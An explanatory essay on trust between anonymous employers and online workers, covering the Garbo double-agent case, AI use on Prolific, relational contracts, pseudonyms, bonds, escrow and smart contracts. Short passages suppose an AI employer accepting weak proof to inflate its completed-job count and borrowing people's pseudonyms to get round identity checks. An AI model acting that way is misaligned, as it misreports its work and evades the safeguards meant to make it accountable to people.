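During the war, German intelligence relied on one man, Juan Pujol, to recruit and supervise spies it could not meet. In 1941 Pujol, whom the British later codenamed Garbo, persuaded German officials in Madrid to send him to England. According to Masterman, he went to Lisbon instead and spent nine months writing reports using a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable. He explained the Portuguese postmarks by claiming that a courier carried his letters out of England. According to the National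 Archives' description of its released files on the case, his wife Araceli delivered some of the early messages and helped convince his handlers that he was abroad.

Pujol also invented three sub-agents and submitted their expenses, although he couldn't convert pence into shillings. According to *Agent GARBO*, an account by the British security service MI5, he claimed that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine". The Germans trusted him despite such mistakes and made elaborate preparations to attack a convoy he had made up.

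The British brought him to London in April 1942. By 1944 he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented 27 sub-agents, and Harris gave the same number in 1946. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. The Germans paid for the network, partly through Spanish fruit merchants who handed over money in England in return for pesetas in Spain. Popular accounts put the total at about $340,000, but MI5's account gives no figure.

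One way the Germans could check Pujol's work was to judge him by his record, so the British gave him a good one. In November 1942 he reported a convoy leaving for the landings in North Africa, in a letter postmarked before the landings but timed to arrive too late to be useful. MI5 quotes the Germans' reply that his last reports "were magnificent". He later used this record to mislead them when more was at stake. Three days after the Normandy landings in June 1944, he told them that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais. They believed him and kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions waiting there through July and August.

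Outside evidence did not help the Germans either. When an invented agent in Liverpool could have seen more than the British wanted to reveal, Pujol reported that the man had died. The British placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow. Comparing Pujol with other spies did not help, because the British controlled those spies too.

Another double agent, Tate, reported minefields that did not exist. To support the story, he told the Germans about real submarine losses that had other causes. They could confirm that the submarines had sunk but not why. After a mine damaged one submarine in the same general area, they closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own boats.

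The officers who handled the spies should have checked their work. Masterman traces most serious German mistakes to officers who could not judge an agent honestly because they were gaining money or prestige from him, or protecting a comfortable post in a neutral city. Michael Howard, whose official history is quoted in *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* on the history blog Coldspur, thought that Abwehr officers in cities such as Lisbon and Madrid felt they were earning their keep as long as they supplied some kind of information. Pujol's early fantasies therefore passed without his having to bribe the officers.

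From April 1942 Pujol had a government's help, which an ordinary cheat does not. His earlier nine months in Lisbon better show what one person could do alone, and Masterman thought a blunder would soon have exposed him if he had continued that way.

### How often online workers submit AI output

Online workers can now fake some kinds of work by having a chatbot do it. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a paid summarising task, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). Chatbots are unusually well suited to summarising, so the share may be lower for other tasks.

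More recent evidence covers a much wider range of work. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied Prolific, which recruits people for paid research. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly and matched them with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68 percent of these workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1 percent of submissions, and that rate did not detectably rise. They also surveyed 2,500 workers. About 11 percent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study, and a method that concealed individual answers gave 14 percent.

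The 1 percent figure counts permitted help as well as cheating. It leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. However, weekly ChatGPT users may rely on AI more than other workers do. Prolific is among the better sites for data quality, so an anonymous employer advertising elsewhere would probably get worse data.

Using ChatGPT almost never cost a worker his pay. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the others. They also paid for all 60 submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions visibly banning AI. If honest work raises the chance of being paid by only a tenth of a percentage point, the bonus formula implies that an employer would have to offer a $1,000 bonus to get $1 of effort. Yet 99 percent of submissions showed no sign of ChatGPT, so something other than the risk of losing that payment must have kept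 most people from using it. They may have been conscientious, worried about their accounts, or found it quicker to answer a survey than to paste it into a chatbot.

Banning language models does not stop every worker from using them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) told its Prolific participants not to use outside models, then examined those who had pasted in text and judged that a model had very likely written it.

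Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI use on better-paid studies. This fits the worry that higher pay attracts more cheating, although better-paid studies may simply be harder. The 5 percent of workers who used AI most accounted for 64 percent of AI-assisted submissions, so an employer could avoid most of the problem by excluding a few people. To identify them, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signs of quality from many studies. A platform can do this much more easily than an employer that hires each person once.

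### What an AI employer gains and loses

An AI employer's main advantage is that it can check large amounts of evidence closely. Pujol's letters came to about 630,000 words, and MI5 wanted them to provide "confusing bulk". A current AI system could read them all and compare every expense claim with published fares, and it would probably have noticed his mistakes with shillings. In a shop run by an AI, the system could also watch every camera it had access to without its attention lapsing. It would have no comfortable post in Lisbon to protect, but if it were judged by how many jobs it completed, it might accept weak proof for much the same reason.

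*Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, 2025) models an employer that uses AI to produce signals of a worker's ability and effort. As the signals become more accurate, the worker's rent falls and the outcome approaches the one the employer could achieve if it observed ability and effort directly. The basic model assumes that workers cannot tamper with the signals. An extension lets them do so at a cost and deters them with fines, which an anonymous employer has no means of collecting.

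The worker can use AI too. MI5 describes keeping Pujol's network consistent as enormously complex, and a chatbot could now do much of that work for one dishonest freelancer. AI makes it easier to produce false reports, photographs and receipts, which brings back the case in which everyone who fails has a reason to try a fake. It is much less help to a worker who has to deceive a customer waiting for a parcel, or fake the footage from a camera he cannot reach. An AI employer therefore gains most when its evidence comes from a source the worker does not control. If it has no such source, it may have to hire someone to install a camera, and then check that he has pointed it at the right place.

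## Why would a worker believe that an unknown employer will pay?

The employer can also cheat, by taking good work, claiming that the job failed and keeping the bonus. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) describes this happening on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online, often for a few cents each. Employers there could refuse to pay for any reason or none and still keep the work, and workers could not appeal. Some employers advertised unpaid trial tasks that were really the whole job, then rejected everybody's answers. Workers could not easily tell these from honest trials.

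### The cost of doubt

In the base example, a $100 bonus was enough to get effort from a worker who trusted the employer. Suppose he thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the employer will pay. A promise of $100 is then worth $50 to him, so the employer has to promise $200. An employer that always pays would spend $160 on average and keep $80, less than the $120 it would keep by offering no bonus and accepting careless work.

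In general, the bonus has to be $100 divided by the probability that the worker puts on payment.

| Worker's estimate of the chance of payment | Bonus needed | An employer that always pays keeps | An employer that never pays keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $160 | $240 |
| 80% | $125 | $140 | $240 |
| 67% | $150 | $120 | $240 |
| 50% | $200 | $80 | $240 |

Below two-thirds, an honest employer does better by giving up on careful work, while a dishonest one keeps $240 however large a bonus it promises. This is adverse selection with the sides reversed. Doubtful workers demand larger promises, and the employers most willing to make them are those that do not intend to pay.

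### Payment before, after or in instalments

The two sides can change how they share the risk by adjusting when the employer pays. Suppose a longer job has ten equal parts, takes $400 worth of effort in total and pays $600.

| When the employer pays | Most the worker can lose | Most the employer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Nothing | $600 |
| Half in advance, half at the end | $100 | $300 |
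| $60 before each part | Nothing | $60 |
| $60 after each part | $40 | Nothing |
| All at the end | $400 | Nothing |

These figures assume that the employer can recognise good work and that each finished part is useful by itself.

Payment in advance removes the worker's doubt, but he then has no reason to make an effort unless he wants to be hired again. In the base example, the employer could pay before every job and rehire the worker only if the last job succeeded. Being rehired then has to be worth $100 to him, the same as the bonus it replaces. If the work has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each job and he has no other source of income, an advance of about $71 per job is enough. At 60 percent, the advance has to be about $127, more than the $120 that his effort adds. The arrangement also fails if a dismissed worker can return under another name.

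Paying in instalments makes cheating less profitable, but the employer still gains nothing by paying for the last part of the job once it is finished. A worker who expects this will stop before the last part, so the employer has no reason to pay for the part before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier part, so the worker never starts. This argument depends on both sides knowing when the work will end. If there might always be another job, the employer cannot be sure that any payment is the last.

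### Relational contracts

A relational contract is an agreement that both sides keep only because they value future dealings with each other. Clive Bull analysed such agreements in 1987. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2008) cites him for the basic requirement that the relationship's future value must be high enough for both employer and worker to keep their promises voluntarily.

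For the employer, the calculation starts when a job has succeeded and it owes the worker a bonus, b. If it pays, he will trust it next time. If it doesn't, he will never again make an effort for it. The relationship has a probability δ of surviving to another round, a probability δ² of surviving to the one after that, and so on. These add up to δ/(1 − δ), the number of further rounds the employer can expect. An employer that cares only about money therefore pays if

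b ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × the employer's gain per round

In the base example, the employer keeps $160 a round when the worker trusts it and $120 when he does careless work without a bonus, so trust is worth $40 a round. For a $100 bonus to be believable, the employer must expect at least 2.5 more rounds, which requires δ to be at least 0.71. If δ is 0.6, it expects 1.5 more rounds and would pay a bonus of at most $60, which is too little to get any effort, so it might as well offer nothing. In a one-off job, δ is zero, so the worker has no reason to believe any promised bonus.

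The worker's doubts can make an employer more likely to cheat. Suppose δ is 0.8, so the employer expects four more rounds. If the worker trusts it fully, it owes him $100 and has $160 of future gains to protect, so it pays. If he always thinks the chance of payment is only 80 percent, it owes him $125 and gains just $20 from each later round, or $80 in all, so it cheats him. Such an employer would want to earn his trust quickly, perhaps by paying for the first few jobs in advance.

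A smaller δ is enough if workers respond more harshly to cheating. The $40 gain depends on a cheated worker, or his replacement, still being willing to do careless work for nothing. If nobody would work for the employer after it cheated, it would lose $160 a round, and the $100 bonus would be believable with δ as low as 0.39.

The worker also needs to know when to respond. If the employer tells him that a parcel arrived damaged, he may have no way to check. Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that when only the employer can judge the work, the best relational contract ends the relationship after a bad report. The employer then gains less by lying, since it loses the worker whether it calls his work a failure or openly refuses to pay. Honest failures also end the relationship, and in the base example they occur in two jobs in ten. But a worker who fears losing his place needs a smaller bonus to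 work hard. With δ at 0.8 and nothing else to go to, he would make the effort for $68.

The form of pay also depends on how easily the worker could find another job. Brown and colleagues describe a result by Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson that a good wage and the threat of dismissal can keep a worker honest when jobs are scarce. When workers are scarce, the employer has to offer something the worker would lose by leaving, such as a bonus after the work is done. A tight labour market is therefore harder for an unknown employer, which has to rely on the kind of payment that workers have most reason to doubt.

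### When workers share information

An employer has more to lose by cheating if workers tell each other who has cheated them. Suppose it employs twenty people on the terms of the base example, with δ at 0.6, so that each relationship is worth $60 to it in future gains. If the workers do not talk, it will refuse to pay each of them his $100 bonus. If all twenty leave when it cheats any one of them, cheating one worker saves it $100 but loses it $1,200, so it pays.

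But the same employer could cheat all twenty at once. If all their jobs have succeeded, it owes $2,000 and loses only $1,200 by disappearing. Adding more workers doesn't help, because the debt grows as fast as the future gains. A shared record helps protect a worker from being singled out, but not from an exit scam, in which someone who has dealt honestly takes everyone's money at once and vanishes.

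Paying workers at different times reduces the danger that the employer will disappear without paying. If the employer never owes more than five of the twenty workers at once, it can keep at most $500 by disappearing. But a worker usually can't check how many others are waiting to be paid, and an employer planning to disappear would try to hire as many people as possible first.

Information also rarely reaches everyone. Benson and colleagues model a market in which some workers use a rating system and others know only the employers they have come across themselves. Workers who know nothing about an employer turn it down. If k is the share of workers who can see an employer's record, and δ is now the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, it will keep paying as long as wages take no more than this share of the value of the work:

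highest share = 1 − (1 − δ)/k

Suppose δ is 0.9, 20 percent of workers know the employer from experience, and a rating system independently reaches 55 percent of all workers. About 64 percent of workers can then see the employer's record, and the employer will honour wages of up to 84 percent of the value of the work. Without the ratings, the limit falls to 50 percent. If 10 percent of workers or fewer knew the employer's record, it would not honour any wage.

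### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can drop a bad record by taking a new name for free. In its model, many players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Players can see the full history of their partner's current name. In each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

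If names are permanent, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. This stops working if players can change names freely, because a cheat can collect his payoff of 2 and return looking like a newcomer. In theory, everybody could refuse to cooperate ever again after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation throughout the market.

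Friedman and Resnick consider a rule that imposes dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players may cheat them some of the time. Anyone who abandons an old name has to go through this again, so keeping a good one becomes worthwhile. The rule is unfair to most newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, and it wastes some of the gains from trade. But Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement can do significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. In their model, the dues reduce the gains from full cooperation by about 5 percent if players stay for ten rounds on average, and by about 11 percent if they stay for five.

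In the online trade in cards for the game Magic, a trader without an established reputation had to send his card first. A new employer could similarly pay in advance. In the base example, suppose workers insist on $40 in advance from any new employer and do careless work in return. The employer then keeps $80 from the job, instead of the $160 it would keep if the worker trusted it. If it had to go through only one such job under a new name, starting again would cost it $80, which would not deter it from keeping a $100 bonus it owed. Two such jobs would cost it $160, which is enough to deter it if it expects to stay in business. But if it could owe $2,000 to twenty workers at once, workers would have to demand 25 such jobs before trusting it.

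A new employer might prefer to build its reputation by starting with very small jobs. Friedman and Resnick show that this kind of slow start is less efficient than paying dues, because it wastes opportunities to trade, whereas dues are received by someone else.

An entry fee for each new name works in much the same way, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude honest people with little money. The richest cheats may still find it worth paying.

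Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity, confirms that he has not had one before, and signs the new pseudonym without seeing it. They compare the cryptographic method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other people can verify the signature but cannot identify the owner. The intermediary might still guess who the owner is if a new name appears soon after a request, so a cautious owner waits before using it.

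Such a system would let a human employer stay anonymous while committing to a single reputation. An AI system with no legal identity would have nothing to show the intermediary. It could borrow a person's pseudonym, but if it could persuade or pay one person to lend one, it could probably find others, so its promise to keep a single lasting reputation would lose its value.

### Trading with numbered strangers

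Lasting identifiers can help firms and workers cooperate when nobody enforces the quality of work. *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment on such a market, with more workers than jobs. Most trades began with a private offer to a particular partner, and the two sides shared the gains equally. Firms punished low effort by ending the relationship, while lasting partnerships had high effort and generous pay.

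The 2008 experiment kept the same rules but made workers scarce. Each session had ten firms and seven workers, identified only by numbers, who traded for 15 rounds. A firm offered a wage between 1 and 100 and asked for an effort between 1 and 10. The worker who accepted received the wage regardless of the effort he then chose. Higher effort cost him more, and the firm earned ten times his effort minus the wage. A worker without a contract received 5 points for the round.

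Brown and colleagues ran this market in three versions with 255 students in Zurich. In the main version, everyone kept the same ID number throughout, so a firm could make another offer to a worker it liked. In the second, the computer reshuffled the numbers every round, so nobody could recognise an earlier partner. In the third, the computer forced workers to deliver the effort they had agreed to.

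Workers made much more effort when they kept their ID numbers than when the computer reshuffled them. Firms paid their current workers more than other firms were offering, and a worker who had made the maximum effort was almost certain to receive another high offer from the same firm. Lasting relationships were much less common when the computer enforced effort, which suggests that people formed them to prevent cheating and not just for convenience. Without that enforcement, lasting relationships were still less common than in the 2004 market, where jobs were scarce, but the market performed no worse overall.

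Workers' effort stayed high until it fell sharply near the end, even though the students knew that the game would end after 15 rounds. If everybody had been selfish and known that everybody else was, the argument about the last instalment would have applied, and there would have been no cooperation. Workers would have made the minimum effort in the final round, and therefore in every earlier one. One explanation is that some people are fair and firms cannot tell who they are, which gives selfish workers a reason to imitate them while there are still good wages to earn.

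These experiments are encouraging for a pseudonymous employer, because students who knew each other only as numbers built working relationships. But firms could not withhold the wage, so only workers could take the money and fail to deliver. The experiments are therefore better evidence about payment in advance than about whether workers will trust a promised bonus. The students also could not change their numbers, which removed the problem that Friedman and Resnick studied.

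### Non-payment on Mechanical Turk

Employers on Mechanical Turk could withhold payment, and Benson and colleagues measured how often they did. Amazon gave workers no way to rate employers, so volunteers ran a separate site, Turkopticon, where workers scored employers on fairness, generosity, promptness and communication. By November 2013 it held 105,909 reviews of 23,031 employers. Writing reviews took time, and favorable ones attracted competitors for a good employer's limited supply of tasks.

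One research assistant picked tasks from employers with good ratings, bad ratings or no ratings. A second assistant completed them carefully without knowing the employers' ratings. Employers with good ratings rejected about 1 percent of 223 tasks, unrated employers about 4 percent of 164, and badly rated employers about 7 percent of 211. The difference between well-rated and badly rated employers was too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between well-rated and unrated employers was less certain.

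Even the badly rated employers paid for more than nine tasks in ten, although nobody could force them to, so a 50 percent estimate looks far too low for this market. If workers expected an unrated employer to pay 96 percent of the time, the $100 bonus in the base example would have to rise by less than $5. But the tasks paid between 16 and 28 cents on average, and an employer that pays 25 cents it could have kept might not pay $100, especially if it doesn't expect to need the worker again.

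The assistant earned $2.83 an hour from well-rated employers and just under $2 from the others. Only about a fifth of that gap came from work that was rejected and so went unpaid. The rest came from tasks that paid less for the time they took, which the worker could not know until he had started.

In another experiment, Benson and colleagues tested how reputation affects hiring. They created 36 employer accounts and posted 8 to 12 favourable reviews for each of 12 accounts, 8 to 12 unfavourable reviews for each of another 12, and none for the rest. The accounts took turns offering the same job for an hour at a time over three days. The job paid 20 cents for finding the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt.

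Compared with employers with bad reviews, those with good reviews received work 84 percent faster and those with no reviews received it 36 percent faster. These figures leave out the last 12 hours, when a worker noticed the pattern and exposed the fake reviews on Reddit. Using an earlier estimate of how workers on the site respond to pay, Benson and colleagues calculate that an unreviewed employer would have had to offer 37 cents, and a badly reviewed one 59 cents, to recruit as fast as a well-reviewed employer did at 20 cents. A good reputation did not improve the quality of the work, as between 61 and 63 percent of submissions were free of errors in all three groups.

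The experiment also showed that an employer could easily fake a good record. The favourable reviews were copied from real ones about other employers, and around ten of them sped up recruitment by about a third compared with having none. Workers took until the third day to realise that 24 accounts with suspiciously similar names and reviews were fake, and they might never have noticed a single fake account.

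Turkopticon also went down seven times over about a year, for an average of about ten hours each time, and Benson and colleagues used these outages to see who depended on it. Employers with bad ratings were barely affected, presumably because the people working for them did not check. Among well-rated employers, those that rarely posted jobs lost workers, while those that often posted jobs gained them. An anonymous employer with a good record but few past jobs is like the employers that lost workers, because its reputation helps only while workers can look it up.

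Before July 2014, an employer with bad ratings could open a new account by doing little more than filling in a form. Benson and colleagues were puzzled that many kept their old accounts, perhaps partly because they could still find workers who never checked ratings. When the researchers asked 100 job seekers how they chose whom to work for, only 55 mentioned Turkopticon. In July 2014, Amazon began requiring employers to give a legal name, a physical address and a tax or social security number. This made a bad reputation harder to escape, but employers could no longer be anonymous to Amazon.

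## Can deposits, escrow or self-executing contracts replace a court?

An employer has little reason to protect its reputation by paying for the last job it will ever offer. Two strangers who expect to deal only once can instead risk a deposit before the work starts, or place the money in escrow, where neither of them can take it.

### Bonds

In the base example, the worker keeps a rent of $40 because the employer cannot fine him for failing. A bond is money he hands over beforehand and loses if he fails or cheats, so it works like a fine collected in advance.

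Suppose he pays $40 to get the job, and the employer still promises $100 for success and nothing for failure. If he makes the effort, he expects to receive $80, which covers the $40 payment and $40 of effort. If he shirks, he expects $40, which covers only the payment. He still gains nothing by shirking, but the employer now keeps $200 instead of $160. Economists usually credit the idea to Gary Becker and George Stigler, whose 1974 paper, *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, is about keeping law enforcers honest.

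A bond can also replace the high wages that make dismissal a threat. In the earlier example, the job took $40 worth of effort a day and the employer needed ten days on average to catch a shirker. If the worker could find an equally good job within a day, the wage had to be $448 a day. With a refundable bond of $400, a wage of $40 a day is enough, because shirking saves the worker $40 a day but carries a one-in-ten chance each day of losing the $400.

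The worker may not have the money for a bond, just as he may not have the money to buy the whole project in advance. The employer could build up the bond by holding back part of the first few payments, but the worker would then be working for less than the job costs him, with only a promise that he will get the rest later. Even a worker with savings gives up the use of his money while it is deposited. Mamageishvili and Schlegel (2019), in *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification*, count this as a cost of any deposit, along with interest on borrowed money and the risk that the system holding the deposit fails. They add that huge penalties are impractical because somebody has to deposit the full amount even if nobody expects to impose it. This rules out Mirrlees's enormous fines for rare outcomes.

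The employer may also keep the bond, so it can make money without having a job to offer. For example, it could collect $4,000 by taking $40 from each of a hundred applicants and disappearing.

Fraudsters already advertise jobs that do not exist and charge applicants for training, equipment or registration. Experienced workers have learned to ignore employers who ask for money first. An honest anonymous employer that demands a bond from workers would therefore lose many of the applicants it most wants.

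### Hostages

A bond is less tempting to steal if its holder has no use for it. The economist Oliver Williamson called this kind of security a hostage. It is valuable to the giver but nearly worthless to the holder, whereas both sides usually value collateral equally. In his example, retold in *The Language of Law and Economics* (Parisi 2017), a besieged king who has to hand over one of his two daughters sends the uglier one, because the enemy is less likely to keep her.

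Suppose the worker in the base example puts up a hostage, something worth $40 to him and nothing to the employer, and loses it if the job fails. A $60 bonus for success then gives him the same incentive as $100 did before. The employer expects to pay $48 and keep $192. That is $8 less than with a cash bond, because an honest worker fails two times in ten and the employer gains nothing from the $40 hostage when he does. However, the employer can no longer profit by collecting hostages from people it never meant to hire.

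Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, shows that when cheating is always detected, a hostage works if it is worth more to the giver than he would gain by cheating. His main example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. The employer can then spend money on training him with less fear that he will leave, since leaving would mean moving again. The purchase may also signal that he doesn't expect a better offer elsewhere, because a person who did would have been slower to buy. Raub notes that his simplest model implausibly implies that people would willingly put up hostages of any value. In practice, an honest person won't risk very much, because he could fall ill or have bad luck.

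For most online workers, the closest thing to a hostage is their ratings. The employer has no use for these ratings but can still threaten to destroy them unless the worker works for free. Workers who can review an employer can threaten its record in the same way. Either side can use a hostage for extortion if it can destroy the hostage without having to justify itself to anyone.

### Escrow

In escrow, the employer pays the agreed sum to a third party, the worker checks that it has arrived and does the job, and the third party then pays him. *Escrows are optics* (2021) explains that in a sale, a seller who keeps the goods gains nothing, because the buyer will never release the payment.

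Escrow gives the employer a weaker incentive to be honest than it gives the worker. Suppose an employer has put $100 in escrow for painting a wall, and the money can be released only with its approval. Once the wall is painted, the employer gains nothing by approving it. It could offer to approve the work if the painter sends $50 back, and he might accept because he would otherwise get nothing. If the employer can recover the money by complaining, it has a reason to complain even when the work is good. Paying the painter automatically after a deadline protects him if the employer goes silent, but somebody still has to decide what happens when the employer objects.

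A judge may take a bribe, as an inspector might, but here it could come from the employer as well as the worker. Suppose a judge earns $5 a case and would lose all his future business if anyone caught him. A $100 bribe is worth taking unless he expects at least 20 more cases, or 40 if he would get caught only half the time. A judge who handles many small disputes is therefore safer than one asked to settle a single large one.

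An honest judge can still be fooled, because he usually sees the same photographs and tracking numbers as the employer and has less reason to study them closely. If he has to visit the wall himself, hiring him may cost more than hiring the painter.

The judge can also steal the money, unless he has an identity and a business to lose. People trust large platforms because they have both, but these platforms don't suit an anonymous employer well. Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, notes that such intermediaries charge a lot (Amazon takes 6 to 25 percent of the price of goods), often know who their customers are, and have to obey the law where they operate.

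### Why fair exchange needs a third party

Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can guarantee both sides a fair exchange without a third party. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner survey this work in *Fair Exchange*. They consider two people swapping digital items over a network, such as a file for an electronic payment. The exchange is fair if an honest participant never loses anything valuable, even when the other stops partway or sends the wrong thing.

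The proof, credited to Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi (1980), starts by supposing that a fair procedure without a third party exists. The worker and the employer take turns sending messages, so one message must complete the employer's copy of the file. A distrustful worker will send it only if he already has the payment, since otherwise the employer could stop and keep the file without paying. But if he already has the payment, he can stop and leave the employer without a usable file. Either way someone can be cheated, so the procedure is not fair.

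Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without some participant that everyone trusts from the start, even on a network where messages arrive on time. The problem therefore isn't due only to slow networks, where neither side can tell a delayed message from a missing one.

The theorem is about guarantees, and it implies only that two strangers who will accept no risk must find someone they both trust. People often trade fairly without a guarantee because they are decent or want to trade again, and paying in small instalments limits how much anyone can lose.

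Pagnia and colleagues describe "optimistic" procedures, in which the third party steps in only after a failure or a dispute. If it can cancel a payment, as a card company can, the employer should pay first and ask for a refund if the work never arrives. Work is harder to cancel, because the worker can't get back the time spent on it. The third party must also be available when needed, and both sides must know what rules it will follow.

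The third party can check a delivered file against a description only if the description is exact. "High performance" is too vague to check. If the employer provides an automatic test, a worker who sees it can write something that passes without doing the job. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a test that looks for certain keywords in a text, which anyone can pass by stringing the keywords together.

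### Self-executing contracts

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single one can alter it. Some blockchains run programs, called smart contracts, that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Hiring a painter through a smart contract might work as follows.

1. The employer publishes a program and puts $100 into it. The rules state who gets the money and when.
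2. The painter reads the rules and sees that the $100 is there. He doesn't need to know who the employer is.
3. He paints the wall.
4. Someone sends the program a message reporting that the wall is finished.
5. The program checks that the message came from an authorised account and pays him.

The money cannot leave in any other way, provided the program has no mistakes in it. This answers well the worker's main worry about an anonymous employer, that the money will not be there. In step 4, however, the program has to act on whatever the message reports, because it cannot check the wall itself. Programmers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any person or device that reports outside facts to a blockchain, and whoever controls it has the same power as an escrow judge.

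Better programming does not stop one side from abandoning an escrow procedure partway. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) proves mathematically that an escrow program for physical goods pays out the right amounts. The proof assumes that both sides follow the procedure to the end, but the paper notes that a buyer who has received the goods can choose not to confirm receipt. The possible remedies "all fall short in one or the other way", according to the manual for Solidity, a common language for smart contracts, which Goharshady quotes.

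### Buying a file that both sides can identify

The oracle problem disappears when the program can identify what the employer is buying. For this case, Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed a contract that relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code completely. Both sides know the hash of the right file before they trade.

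Suppose the price is $100 and each side adds a deposit of $50. The seller sends the encrypted file, and the buyer decrypts it and compares its hash with the one he expected. If they match, he accepts, the seller receives the $100, and both sides get their deposits back. If they don't match, he forwards what he received to the program, which repeats the comparison. If the program also finds a mismatch, the buyer gets all his money back and the seller loses his deposit. Otherwise, the seller gets paid and the buyer loses his deposit.

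Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari show that if the buyer and seller care only about money, honesty is the best choice for both at every stage, however small the deposits. A seller who wants to do harm can still send unreadable nonsense, and the program then destroys both deposits and the payment. If the buyer never responds, the money stays locked up permanently.

This works for a copy of an existing film or data set but not for commissioned work, because nobody can calculate the hash of a report that hasn't been written. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest selling a physical object by leaving it in a locked box and treating the digital key as the file. The buyer then needs some assurance that the object was in the box when it was locked. They accept that the problem becomes much harder, and perhaps impossible to solve without a third party, when the buyer cannot check the delivery independently.

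### Deposits from both sides

Some designers tried to have the two sides judge the work themselves. Goharshady describes the best-known scheme, BitHalo. For a $100 job, the employer deposits $200 and the worker deposits $100. At the deadline, each reports whether the work was done. If both say it was, the worker gets $200 and the employer gets $100, so the employer has paid the worker $100. If both say it wasn't, each gets a full refund. If they disagree, the program destroys all $300.

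| Reports | Worker gains or loses | Employer gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Both report "done" | +$100 | −$100 |
| Both report "not done" | $0 | $0 |
| They disagree | −$100 | −$200 |

These figures leave out the value of the work and the effort it took. The scheme's supporters argued that since both sides know the truth, each will expect the other to report it, and neither can gain by being the only one to lie.

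Goharshady shows that this argument fails because the two sides do not report at the same time. A worker who has done nothing can report "done" as soon as reporting opens. The employer sees this report and must either agree, which costs it $100, or tell the truth, which costs it $200. If it cares only about money, it agrees. The employer can likewise cheat by reporting "not done" first when the wall is finished. The worker then loses his wages if he agrees, and his $100 deposit as well if he objects. Either side can win by getting its report onto the blockchain first, for example by paying a higher transaction fee.

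Having both sides submit sealed reports and open them afterwards, as in a sealed-bid auction, would not stop extortion in the deposit scheme. Auction bidders want to hide their bids, but a cheat wants the other side to know his report and can send them the secret number that unseals it. A further rule could stop that particular trick by giving the whole pot to anyone who submits the other side's secret number early. Goharshady argues, however, that no program can rule out extortion in general unless it relies on a third party or on people willing to lose money to punish a cheat.

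The exception for people who will punish a cheat may be important, because many people would rather lose another $100 than reward someone who has robbed them. An employer that hires often might also refuse to give in out of self-interest. Refusing costs it an extra $100, which it recovers if this deters even one later worker from trying the same thing. On a public blockchain, later workers can see the destroyed deposits, provided the employer keeps using the same account. A worker doing a single job has no such reason to refuse, so an unscrupulous employer has the advantage over him.

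The two parties can also lose their deposits through honest disagreement, for example about whether a patchy wall counts as painted. If that happened in one job out of twenty, the destroyed deposits would cost an average of $15 per job. The worker also has to find $100 before he can start, so the first objection to bonds applies here too.

### Occasional checks and paid juries

Mamageishvili and Schlegel instead have the program pay for a real check in some cases and rely on the threat of one in the rest. In the simplest version, the program picks a random share of jobs and asks the worker for proof. If the job takes $40 worth of effort, proving the work was done costs the worker another $40, and keeping money on deposit costs 1 percent of the amount, their formulas imply that the program should check about one job in ten.

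In the version that suits the employer best, it deposits about $438 for each job. If the program requires proof and the worker has it, he receives the whole deposit. Otherwise the employer gets it back. An honest worker earns $44 on average, which covers his effort and the occasional cost of proof. Checks and deposits together cost about $8 a job, compared with about $40 if the program checked every job. But an honest worker gets nothing nine times in ten, so the arrangement would suit only someone who does many jobs or does not mind the risk. It also depends on the worker's proof being reliable.

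Mamageishvili and Schlegel suggest that randomly chosen members of the blockchain network could examine a photograph or video for a fee. Kleros, a dispute service built on the Ethereum blockchain, works similarly. People who want to serve as jurors deposit tokens, and the system randomly draws a jury from them. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those who vote against it lose part of their deposit.

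This pays jurors for agreeing with each other, so it shares the weaknesses of peer prediction. If each juror judges correctly 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of a three-person jury is right about 97 percent of the time. But if a good fake would fool all of them, three jurors are no better than one. How often jurors agree would therefore be weak evidence of how often they are right.

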